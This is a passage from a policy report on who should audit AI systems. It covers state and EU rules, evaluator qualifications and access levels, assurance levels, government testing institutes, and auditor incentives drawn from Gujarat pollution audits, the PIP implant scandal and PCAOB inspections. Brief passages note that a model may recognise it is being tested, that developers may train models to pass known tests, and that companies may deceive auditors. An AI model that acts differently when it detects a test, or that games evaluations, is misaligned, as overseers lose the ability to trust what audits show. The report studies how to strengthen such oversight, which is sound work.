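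| Virginia HB 797 | No | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Possible bill in early 2027 |
| White House accord | By voluntary promise only | Undefined | Whether the company's safety controls work | No publication rule for audit reports among the agreed deadlines | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |

### Reasons for and against

Supporters of the state laws mostly argue that someone has to start regulating. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes Pritzker as saying that states must protect people because the federal government is "unwilling to step in". Governor Gavin Newsom of California cited recent incidents and also called for national rules. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised SB 813 for leaving technical requirements out of the statute, where they might become obsolete before anyone applied them. The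 group was referring to the draft with a standing commission, but the enacted law keeps some of this flexibility by requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly.

TechNet, a technology trade association, objected that the states are creating a patchwork, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. It feared that developers would face incompatible sets of "best practices". SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept audits done for similar purposes, where practicable. Illinois and California could still disagree on whether an auditor is competent.

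The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could judge standards for fields as different as healthcare and finance. The enacted law has no commission and requires the agency to consult working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency needs the engineers' knowledge of how the systems work, but the engineers will also help write the criteria for the people who may audit their employers.

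The Business Software Alliance worried that designation would favour particular methods too early. That concern applies less to a law under which applicants propose their own methods, but the agency still has to accept or reject them, and its early decisions will show later applicants what to copy. The alliance also complained that the bill set no minimum experience for auditors. This still holds, because SB 813 requires only that the agency consider whether an IVO has "sufficient technical expertise".

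OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. The committee's analysis doesn't give OpenAI's reasons. A large developer might prefer an audit of its own framework to detailed rules written by a state, and it can afford an audit more easily than a smaller rival that has just passed $500 million in revenue.

Anthropic's reasons are clearer because its position has changed. In 2024 it favoured outside testing but wanted industry, government and academics to try out a testing system before anyone settled the standards. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and compared AI models to aircraft. He wanted compulsory testing by qualified third parties for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and power for the authorities to block a model that failed.

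The framework Anthropic published with the essay would require more of developers than Illinois does. Evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report, so an evaluator who doubted the score of 30 on the biological weapons test could run the test again. Evaluators would also publish their own review, including any disagreement with the developer's main conclusions. Government or pooled funding could make them less dependent on the companies they assess.

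## Who is qualified to assess general-purpose AI models?

The yearly audits in Illinois and those that six companies promised the White House mainly concern developers of general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. A chatbot, a coding agent and the CV tool could all run on the same model. The EU has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. It has also begun to work out who is qualified to assess these models.

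### Why accreditation is a poor fit

The UK government held back on accreditation because standards were lacking, and they are lacking in this field too. The Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement even on the key risks and how they might arise. Take the developer whose model scored 30 on a test of its ability to help build a biological weapon, against a threshold of 40. An accreditation body would struggle to judge whether the questions cover what an attacker would need to know.

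The accreditation body would also need assessors who understand the work they are watching. To assess a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, they would need to know something about both virology and language models. Few people know both, and developers and evaluators are probably already trying to hire them.

Secrecy makes it harder for an accreditation body to witness a test, because it needs permission from both the developer and the evaluator to see confidential material. Developers guard a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Evaluators guard their test questions because a model may learn published answers during training, and a good question about weapons could help an attacker.

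Finally, certification usually covers a stated purpose, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. Its developer may not know that one customer uses it to score job applicants, or that another has connected it to laboratory equipment. An assessor has to guess which uses matter, including uses nobody has thought of yet.

### What the EU asks of evaluators

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models with systemic risk and reduce the risks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models.

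A company can skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed for the same risk. It can also skip it if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds no qualified evaluator. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Under the code, a qualified evaluator has significant expertise in the relevant risk and experience in evaluating models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect confidential information. The developer must give the evaluator adequate access, information and time. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's test questions and the model's answers without permission, a restriction that makes it harder to train the next model to pass the tests.

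Developers are the first to apply this definition, and it gives them a lot of discretion. A developer might accept a consultancy with two biologists and no experience of language models, or reject every applicant and use the second exception. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, therefore plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

The office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces the workshop report, published in October. It lists expertise in the subject, skill in assessing systemic risk, and freedom from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence" as requirements. An evaluator partly owned by the developer would presumably score badly on financial independence. One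 that let the developer decide which tests to run would lack operational independence, even if no money changed hands. Participants generally liked the proposal but asked for clarification on several points, including how to score financial and management independence. The office describes the report as its current view, which may change.

Scores suit this field better than a single pass mark, because an evaluator may be excellent on cyberattacks and useless on biology. But if the office sets a strict standard for who is qualified, more developers can plausibly say they found no qualified evaluator, while a loose standard can let a weak evaluation satisfy the code. Publishing the scores by type of risk would help, since the office could then ask a developer why it had passed over an available evaluator with a high score.

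According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the office chose workshop participants for their experience evaluating models or their influential work on governance. So some of them were probably commenting on criteria that will later apply to them. This is hard to avoid when so few people know the subject. The criteria won't apply to experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations under Article 92.

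### What each kind of access allows an assessor to conclude

The code doesn't settle how much access is enough, and the answer limits what even the best evaluator can find out.

An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers. This is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, because one working example is sufficient, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't. If 1,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million attempts would succeed about 3,000 times. The calculation assumes that the evaluator is as skilled at prompting the model as attackers will be.

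A refusal is also ambiguous, because the model may be unable to answer, it may be able to answer but decline, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. Brundage and colleagues therefore want evaluators to test versions of the model without safeguards, to see how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed.

Grey-box access adds some internal evidence, such as training and testing logs or the model's logits, which are the scores it gives to each possible next word. When a model answers a question about a virus wrongly, the logits may show that the right answer scored almost as high. In that case, an evaluator who saw only the answer would underestimate the model.

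An evaluator with white-box access has the model's weights, and so can examine its internal activity, look for signs that it has recognised a test, and train it further. If a few hundred training examples raise the model's weapons score from 30 to 55, it may already have had the ability, or the examples may have taught it something new, so the evaluator has to choose them carefully. An attacker who stole the weights could train the model in the same way.

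Testing a model doesn't show how its developer behaves. Documents and interviews can show whether staff tested the version they released, how often they repeated a test before reporting a score, and who approved the release. They can also reveal a more capable model that the company uses only internally, which an evaluator querying the public product would not find. But an interview can't confirm that a reported score is correct, so evaluators need access to both the model and the company to reach a broad conclusion.

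Deeper access increases the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices, in test environments that also prevent the developer from watching the tests. OpenMined, which builds software for working with data that its owners don't want to share, has tried a version of this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. In comments on draft rules for the Commission's own evaluations, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, argued that depth of access significantly affects how rigorous the evaluations are and how far others can trust the findings.

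### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much checking the auditor did. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The level describes how confident the auditor can be in the audit's conclusions, so an audit with a high AAL could still find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

**AAL-1** is an audit of one system. The auditor queries several versions of the model, sees its logits and written reasoning, can switch filters off, and gets a few internal documents and interviews. She could run her own tests for weapons risks and would probably notice an obvious danger. She would largely have to take the developer's word on how it trained the model and whether it has other models.

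**AAL-2** lets the auditor rely mainly on direct evidence. She reruns a sample of the developer's tests, so she could check the score of 30. She also reads the unredacted safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough), interviews staff across the company, and verifies that the model she examined is the one in use. These checks should expose carelessness and selective reporting in the areas she samples, but they could miss problems elsewhere or a sustained effort to deceive her.

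**AAL-3** covers the whole company over several years. Auditors have white-box access to every model and can examine any decision. They also track how the company uses its computing power, which should reveal any large undisclosed training run. An oversight body receives the full reports and can inspect the audit itself. The remaining danger is deception sophisticated enough to corrupt the monitoring.

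At **AAL-4**, auditors assume the company is trying to cheat and has ample resources to do so. Several teams work independently, inspect facilities at short notice, test computer chips for tampering and pay rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the US and China.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 | Who would audit |
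|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Already | One evaluator or a small team |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Accredited evaluators, with specialists |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Several accredited auditors |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Lead auditors and specialists, probably with government involvement |

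They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The later dates depend on large investments in research, and they say the costs are subject to "very high uncertainty". Still, the lower levels look affordable. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at Illinois's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest companies.

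The levels focus on the company because an accurate audit of one system can still be misleading about the company as a whole. For example, a developer may have a well-protected public chatbot and a version with fewer safeguards for one large customer. An auditor who examined only the public chatbot could truthfully report good results.

Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business from more demanding audits. This is a reason for caution about the paper's view of how many companies need AAL-2. It is less of a reason to doubt the paper's list of things a three-week audit can miss, since publicizing those gaps is unlikely to help evaluators win clients.

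The shortage of qualified people would still be a problem under the proposal, because it relies on accredited auditors from AAL-2 upwards. Brundage and colleagues therefore also call for a new accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements. Someone would have to decide what a biosafety endorsement requires, and the lack of standards would make that difficult too.

### The conditions evaluators want

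An expert with poor working conditions may produce a worse audit than a mediocre one with good access. In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want companies to accept five conditions:

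- The company doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings.
- Several evaluators with different expertise take part, and they may publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings, after a redaction process with a time limit and narrow grounds.
- The company can't retaliate over unwelcome findings, either in court or by cutting off funds.
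- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The last condition is the clearest advance on the EU's "adequate" access, because a supervisor can compare the evaluator's access with that of the developer's own safety team. If the safety team can train the model further and the evaluator can't, the evaluator's access falls short. The first condition may be harder to meet than it looks, since a developer could easily be a customer for an evaluator's other services. The signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, cite a standard called AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms and report early adoption.

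The industry is more guarded about outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, accepts that outsiders can add independence and expertise, but describes their work as a supplement to internal assessment, "where appropriate". On this view, the company decides when outside assessment is appropriate. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether even Anthropic's approach, which goes further than most, would create meaningful oversight.

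Good terms also don't guarantee that evaluators assess the right risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential ways harm arises, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". A team of biologists and hackers might carry out a flawless AAL-2 audit without examining how the model affects a lonely teenager who talks to it every night. Whether evaluators are qualified therefore depends partly on who chose the risks they assess.

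### Should governments test the models themselves?

*Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 study by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, makes the most developed case for public testing. It examines nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft safety, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and finds that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where risks are severe or uncertain, where claims are expensive to verify, and where the information is sensitive. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies and the operators' own staff collect the evidence, but only public bodies judge it.

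Advanced AI shares many of these features. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies participate directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. A government team can hold security clearances, which matters if a good test for weapons risks draws on classified knowledge. It also doesn't depend on the developer for future business. Public bodies are slow to expand, but this is less of a problem when they have only a handful of developers to test.

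For the rest, the same study favours a private market under public oversight. Many firms already know how to audit governance and security, and black-box tests don't require a developer to hand over its most valuable secrets. Private evaluators can hire faster and try different methods. If a government institute did all the testing, everybody would depend on one team's idea of a good test, and that team's mistakes would affect the results for every model.

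This division of labour seems sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Stein and colleagues describe who conducts audits in other industries, and assume that a good match between auditor and risk makes an audit effective. They did not measure whether public audits catch more faults. They estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the US or the EU could need hundreds of employees, but call this a first approximation.

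Other proposals combine the two. The think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to build up a private market with grants and competitions while exploring their own testing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and arrange their funding. It objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves and by assessors they selected. That is slightly overstated, because government institutes also test some models, though mostly by invitation.

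### Government institutes in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government directorate set up in November 2023, is the best argument for testing by public bodies. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracted strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar organisations.

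However, the institute can't compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the early access it relies on is under threat, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. Because the institute needs companies to share future models, it has some reason to be tactful about their current ones, even if nobody pays it.

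The AI Security Institute depends less on developers' goodwill when a model's weights are public, since it can download the model and test it as it likes. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. White-box tests of open models could therefore give it some warning of what is coming, but it still has to ask developers for access to the most capable closed models.

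The American counterpart, a Commerce Department body now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is in a weaker position. An Associated Press report of 8 November, carried by ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), described it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Public testers avoid commercial pressure from developers, but reporting to the White House exposes them to political pressure, and outsiders can't check the centre's results if it doesn't publish them.

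The White House also has a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced models can hack. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House completed it in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the government had not released it. A private evaluator that wanted to use the same method would not have known what it was.

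Unlike the other two, the European Commission has the legal power to demand access to a general-purpose model. Under Article 92 it can do so to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and it can fine a provider that refuses. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing, so it doesn't need hundreds of staff. But it will be competing for those experts with the developers, the private evaluators and the British institute, which all want to hire from the same small group.

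## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor can be accredited and expert, with all the access it needs, and still depend on the provider for next year's contract. How much this distorts audits is hard to tell, because someone has to repeat the auditor's measurements to find out. Economists and a pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat did this, and their trial is the strongest evidence on the question for any kind of audit.

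### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of what they release into air and water. The rules included many of the safeguards people now propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly, about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

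Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement. The regulator approved the changes and took part in the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The sample consisted of 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

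- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked 20% of the readings without warning. They measured the same pollutants at the same spot, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

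Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

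The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants had improved. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were less than 50% over it.

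Since all 233 plants got the whole package, the trial can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors under the old system became more accurate after a surprise back-check, which hints that pay and back-checks each had some effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others, because without back-checks an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win clients. They tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, and warn that the results might fade over time, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

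### What carries over to AI audits

The provider of the CV tool picks and pays its auditor, and it prefers a good report. In Gujarat, where audited companies also picked and paid their auditors, certification and a three-year limit did not stop auditors from inventing results. This is a reason not to rely on accreditation alone, although accreditation bodies at least witness some audits, while Gujarat's regulator did little to check its auditors' work.

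The trial depended on pollution readings having a true value that somebody else could measure again. Some AI audit results can also be measured again. A second auditor could send another 200 pairs of CVs through the same installation. With a standard error of 0.7 points for each audit, the difference between two honest results has a standard error of about 1 point. If the first auditor reported no gap and the back-check found a gap of three points, the supervisor would have good reason to ask questions. Chance could easily explain the difference if the first auditor had reported a gap of two points.

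Both auditors would have to test the same version with the same settings. If the provider issues a new version every three weeks, the audited version would already have been replaced almost half the time when a second auditor did a back-check ten days later, so the provider would need to keep old versions available.

Many other audit findings can't be checked against a true value. Two honest auditors may disagree on whether a provider manages bias "appropriately", or whether 40 is a sensible threshold on a test for biological weapons risks. If a supervisor paid auditors for accuracy on such questions, it would be paying them to guess what the back-checker thinks. Paying for accuracy therefore suits test results better than judgements about management.

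Random assignment also needs auditors who can replace one another. The Gujarat trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, but only a few organisations can test an advanced model for weapons risks. The dirtiest plants in the trial also had reason to fear the regulator, whereas an AI provider that expects no penalty for an unfair CV tool has less reason to fix it, even if the audit report is honest.

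### The breast implant scandal

An auditor can also fail without knowingly reporting anything false. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, had European approval for breast implants filled with medical-grade silicone, but it filled many of them with cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had examined the design documents and reviewed PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, so PIP had time to hide the industrial silicone. In those years, they never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants.

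Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court left the question of compensation to national law.

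National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In a health insurer's case in 2020, the same court held that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. The Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it.

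A duty to act on evidence is weak if the auditor never has to look for any. The EU now requires auditors of medical devices to look. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years and check samples. The EU's 2017 regulation made unannounced audits compulsory, though only once every five years, and required the notified body to test a sample of devices during the visit. The EU also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states examine a notified body together with its national authority. The AI Act has no joint assessments, although other member states can object to a notified body's designation.

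PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, as manufacturers normally do, but nothing in the case shows that payment caused the failure. An auditor assigned to PIP and paid from a pool would also have missed the industrial silicone if it had announced its visits and read only the quality documents. Changing who pays gives auditors a better reason to report the problems they find, but their audits also have to be able to find them.

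### US company audits: inspecting the inspectors

American companies choose and pay their auditors too, subject to oversight by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects audit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year, and others at least every three years. Its staff pick some of a firm's audits, read the files and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. A serious shortfall counts as a deficiency.

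The PCAOB published its latest results for the largest firms in August 2026, covering inspections in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives a combined deficiency rate of 8% for the Big Four, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Deloitte and Ernst & Young had 5% each, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had 34% and 33%. The PCAOB's most recent figure for all inspected firms is 39% for 2024, down from 46% the year before. For auditors of brokerage firms, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported problems in 66% of the audits inspected in 2025.

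A deficiency doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. PCAOB (2026) says so in its report on Deloitte, which found deficiencies in three of 64 audits. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's association, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. But they do show whether the auditor did enough work to justify its opinion, which a supervisor of AI auditors would also want to know.

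#### Can the improvement be trusted?

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer for the board for 12 years, doubts it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he estimates that earlier trends would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, and he calculates the odds of that happening by chance at about 1 in 6,000. A year earlier, the board had published a staff study to explain the firms' improvement, but it published none this time.

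Kramer suspects that the board, or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, removed findings after the firms objected. The law lets firms challenge a draft report but keeps the process secret, so he admits that this is speculation. The board may instead have chosen different audits to inspect, or the firms may have improved. He also asks whether officials who used to work for Ernst & Young, including the board's chairman and the SEC's chief accountant, recused themselves from decisions about that firm. He has no evidence that they intervened.

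The board has become weaker. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%*, 2025). It has approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still has to clear (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). Disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025, and penalties halved to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026).

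The PCAOB's money comes mainly from a yearly fee on listed companies and brokers, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, so none of this happened because audit firms stopped paying. The fee protects the board from the firms it inspects, but the SEC controls its budget and appoints its members. If a supervisor of AI auditors were funded similarly, it would face the same kind of pressure.

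#### From files to systems

The board also plans to change how it inspects audit firms. Its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to focus on how firms control the quality of their work, and to review individual audits to check how those controls operate. "Audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements," he said, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. The board will keep a baseline of ordinary file reviews. In another speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he presented the shift as part of a wider modernisation.

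Choosing between reviewing an audit firm's controls and reading its audit files is like choosing between auditing a provider's management system and testing its product. Inspectors who understand a firm's controls can better pick out suspicious files, and a fault in the controls may affect hundreds of audits. But TÜV Rheinland also examined a quality system, and that system's records did not show the fraud. If the board reads far fewer files, it will find it harder to tell whether the controls work.

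The new standard for those controls takes effect on 15 December 2026, after the SEC approved amendments to it in November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). Earlier in the year, the board had proposed no longer requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

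### How payment changes vigilance

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal for regulatory markets, governments would require AI companies to hire licensed private regulators. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two ways a government could add its own payments to reward these regulators for good work.

In the model, a private regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods, which costs it 1 unit. In the main example, a regulator that invests catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and one that doesn't invest catches none. AI companies can see which kind of regulator they have. They gain speed by skipping safety precautions, but a 60% chance of being caught is enough to deter them.

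The government could pay the regulator a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company it catches, but this fails. If the regulator invests, the companies act safely, so it catches none and loses 1 unit. If it doesn't invest, the companies act unsafely and it loses nothing. It therefore doesn't invest, and the companies act much as they would without a regulator.

The "vigilant incentive" proposed by Bova and colleagues works the other way round. The government always pays the 1.2 units, but takes them back if the regulator missed an unsafe company. Under this scheme, a regulator that invests keeps 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 units. One that doesn't invest misses the unsafe companies, loses the payment and ends up with nothing.

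In simulations where regulators and companies copy whoever is doing better, vigilant payments led many, but not all, regulators to invest. Higher payments would persuade more, but could slow companies down where the risks are low and society would gain from faster progress. The result also applies to other rewards. If a supervisor ranked auditors of hiring tools by how many faults they found, the ranking could act as a bounty, and auditors might exaggerate faults to rank higher.

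In the model, the government discovers every failure, which is a very generous assumption. If it discovered only 8%, a regulator that doesn't invest would keep its payment 92% of the time, and the payment would have to exceed 12.5 units (1/0.08), instead of 1, to make investment worthwhile. Bova and colleagues stress that the government must monitor AI companies itself. They leave out collusion, but acknowledge that a company might reward its regulator with more than the government can offer.

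### How large must the penalty be?

A similar calculation shows how back-checks and penalties work together. Suppose a lenient report on the CV tool is worth $50,000 to the audit firm, mostly because it keeps the client. The supervisor back-checks one audit in ten, and a back-check catches 80% of false reports. The chance of getting caught is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. For a firm that cares only about money, the penalty deters leniency if

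0.08 × penalty > $50,000,

so it must exceed $625,000. More or better back-checks reduce this figure:

| Audits back-checked | False reports a back-check catches | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | $1,250,000 |
| 10% | 80% | $625,000 |
| 20% (as in Gujarat) | 80% | $312,500 |
| 50% | 80% | $125,000 |

For comparison, the US board's penalties in 2025 averaged about $476,000 per disciplinary action, and a large audit client is worth far more than $50,000. But an accounting firm also risks its reputation and its registration, not just a fine.

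Many small AI audit firms couldn't pay $625,000, so the threat would have to be losing their approval. If a firm makes a profit of $100,000 a year from audits, expulsion costs it $625,000 only if it expected to stay in business for more than six years. Expulsion works better as a threat against habitual leniency, because a firm that writes ten lenient reports a year has about a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of being caught at least once that year.

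Large penalties also fall on honest auditors when a back-check is wrong. If back-checks wrongly condemn 2% of honest reports, an honest firm faces an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.02 × $625,000 = $1,250 per audit, which it will probably add to its fee. It may also avoid difficult clients. The supervisor should therefore repeat a back-check before punishing an auditor.

### Four remedies and their costs

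The other approach is to make a lenient report worth less than $50,000. The mildest version is to ban fees that depend on the result, as rules in California and Illinois do. Credit rating agencies accepted something similar in 2008, when New York's attorney general got them to charge for ratings up front. A client can still switch to a competitor the next year, so these rules leave most of the incentive in place.

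| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | The provider can't shop for leniency | A worse match between auditor and system |
| Pooled fees | The provider doesn't pay its auditor directly | Somebody has to set the fee and control the pool |
| Rotation | The auditor has less future income to protect | New auditors have to learn the system |
| Liability | The auditor pays for harm it should have prevented | Slow, uncertain lawsuits and expensive insurance |

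**Assignment** by the supervisor does the most to reduce auditors' incentive to be lenient, because a reputation for leniency no longer wins them clients. But auditors then stop competing on price and quality, unless the supervisor gives more work to those that do well in back-checks. A random draw could also send a specialist in medical images to audit hiring software. The supervisor can prevent this by drawing only from auditors qualified for the system, though the draw achieves little if only two qualify.

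**Pooled fees** work best together with assignment, because a provider that still chooses its auditor can reward leniency by choosing the same firm again. The fee also has to be high enough for auditors to do the work, which is why the researchers in Gujarat nearly doubled the usual price. A flat fee for all AI audits would overpay for a simple chatbot and underpay for a CV tool with several hundred different installations, so the pool would need several rates.

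**Rotation** is the most familiar of the four. EU law generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though it allows some extensions. The United States requires only the partners in charge of the audit to rotate, after five years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of firms in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

Rotation helps more if the provider can't dismiss the auditor early. Suppose the CV tool's auditor makes $50,000 a year in profit from the provider. If it hopes to keep the work for another ten years, an honest but unfavorable report puts $500,000 at risk. With a three-year limit, only $100,000 is at risk after the first year, and nothing is at risk if the provider can't cancel the contract. The auditor may still want to please other potential clients, as Gujarat's auditors evidently did.

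Each change of auditor also loses some of what the previous auditor learned. If a new auditor needs ten extra days to understand the CV tool, changing auditors every year adds ten days of work a year, while changing every three years adds an average of just over three. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits.

**Liability** doesn't require a supervisor to choose auditors or set fees, and it gives insurers a reason to ask how the auditors they cover work. But victims have to discover the harm and prove that a better audit would have prevented it. A rejected job applicant is unlikely to be able to do either. A French court found TÜV Rheinland negligent 11 years after inspectors uncovered the fraud. Auditors may also respond by promising to examine less, which lowers their risk without making the system safer.

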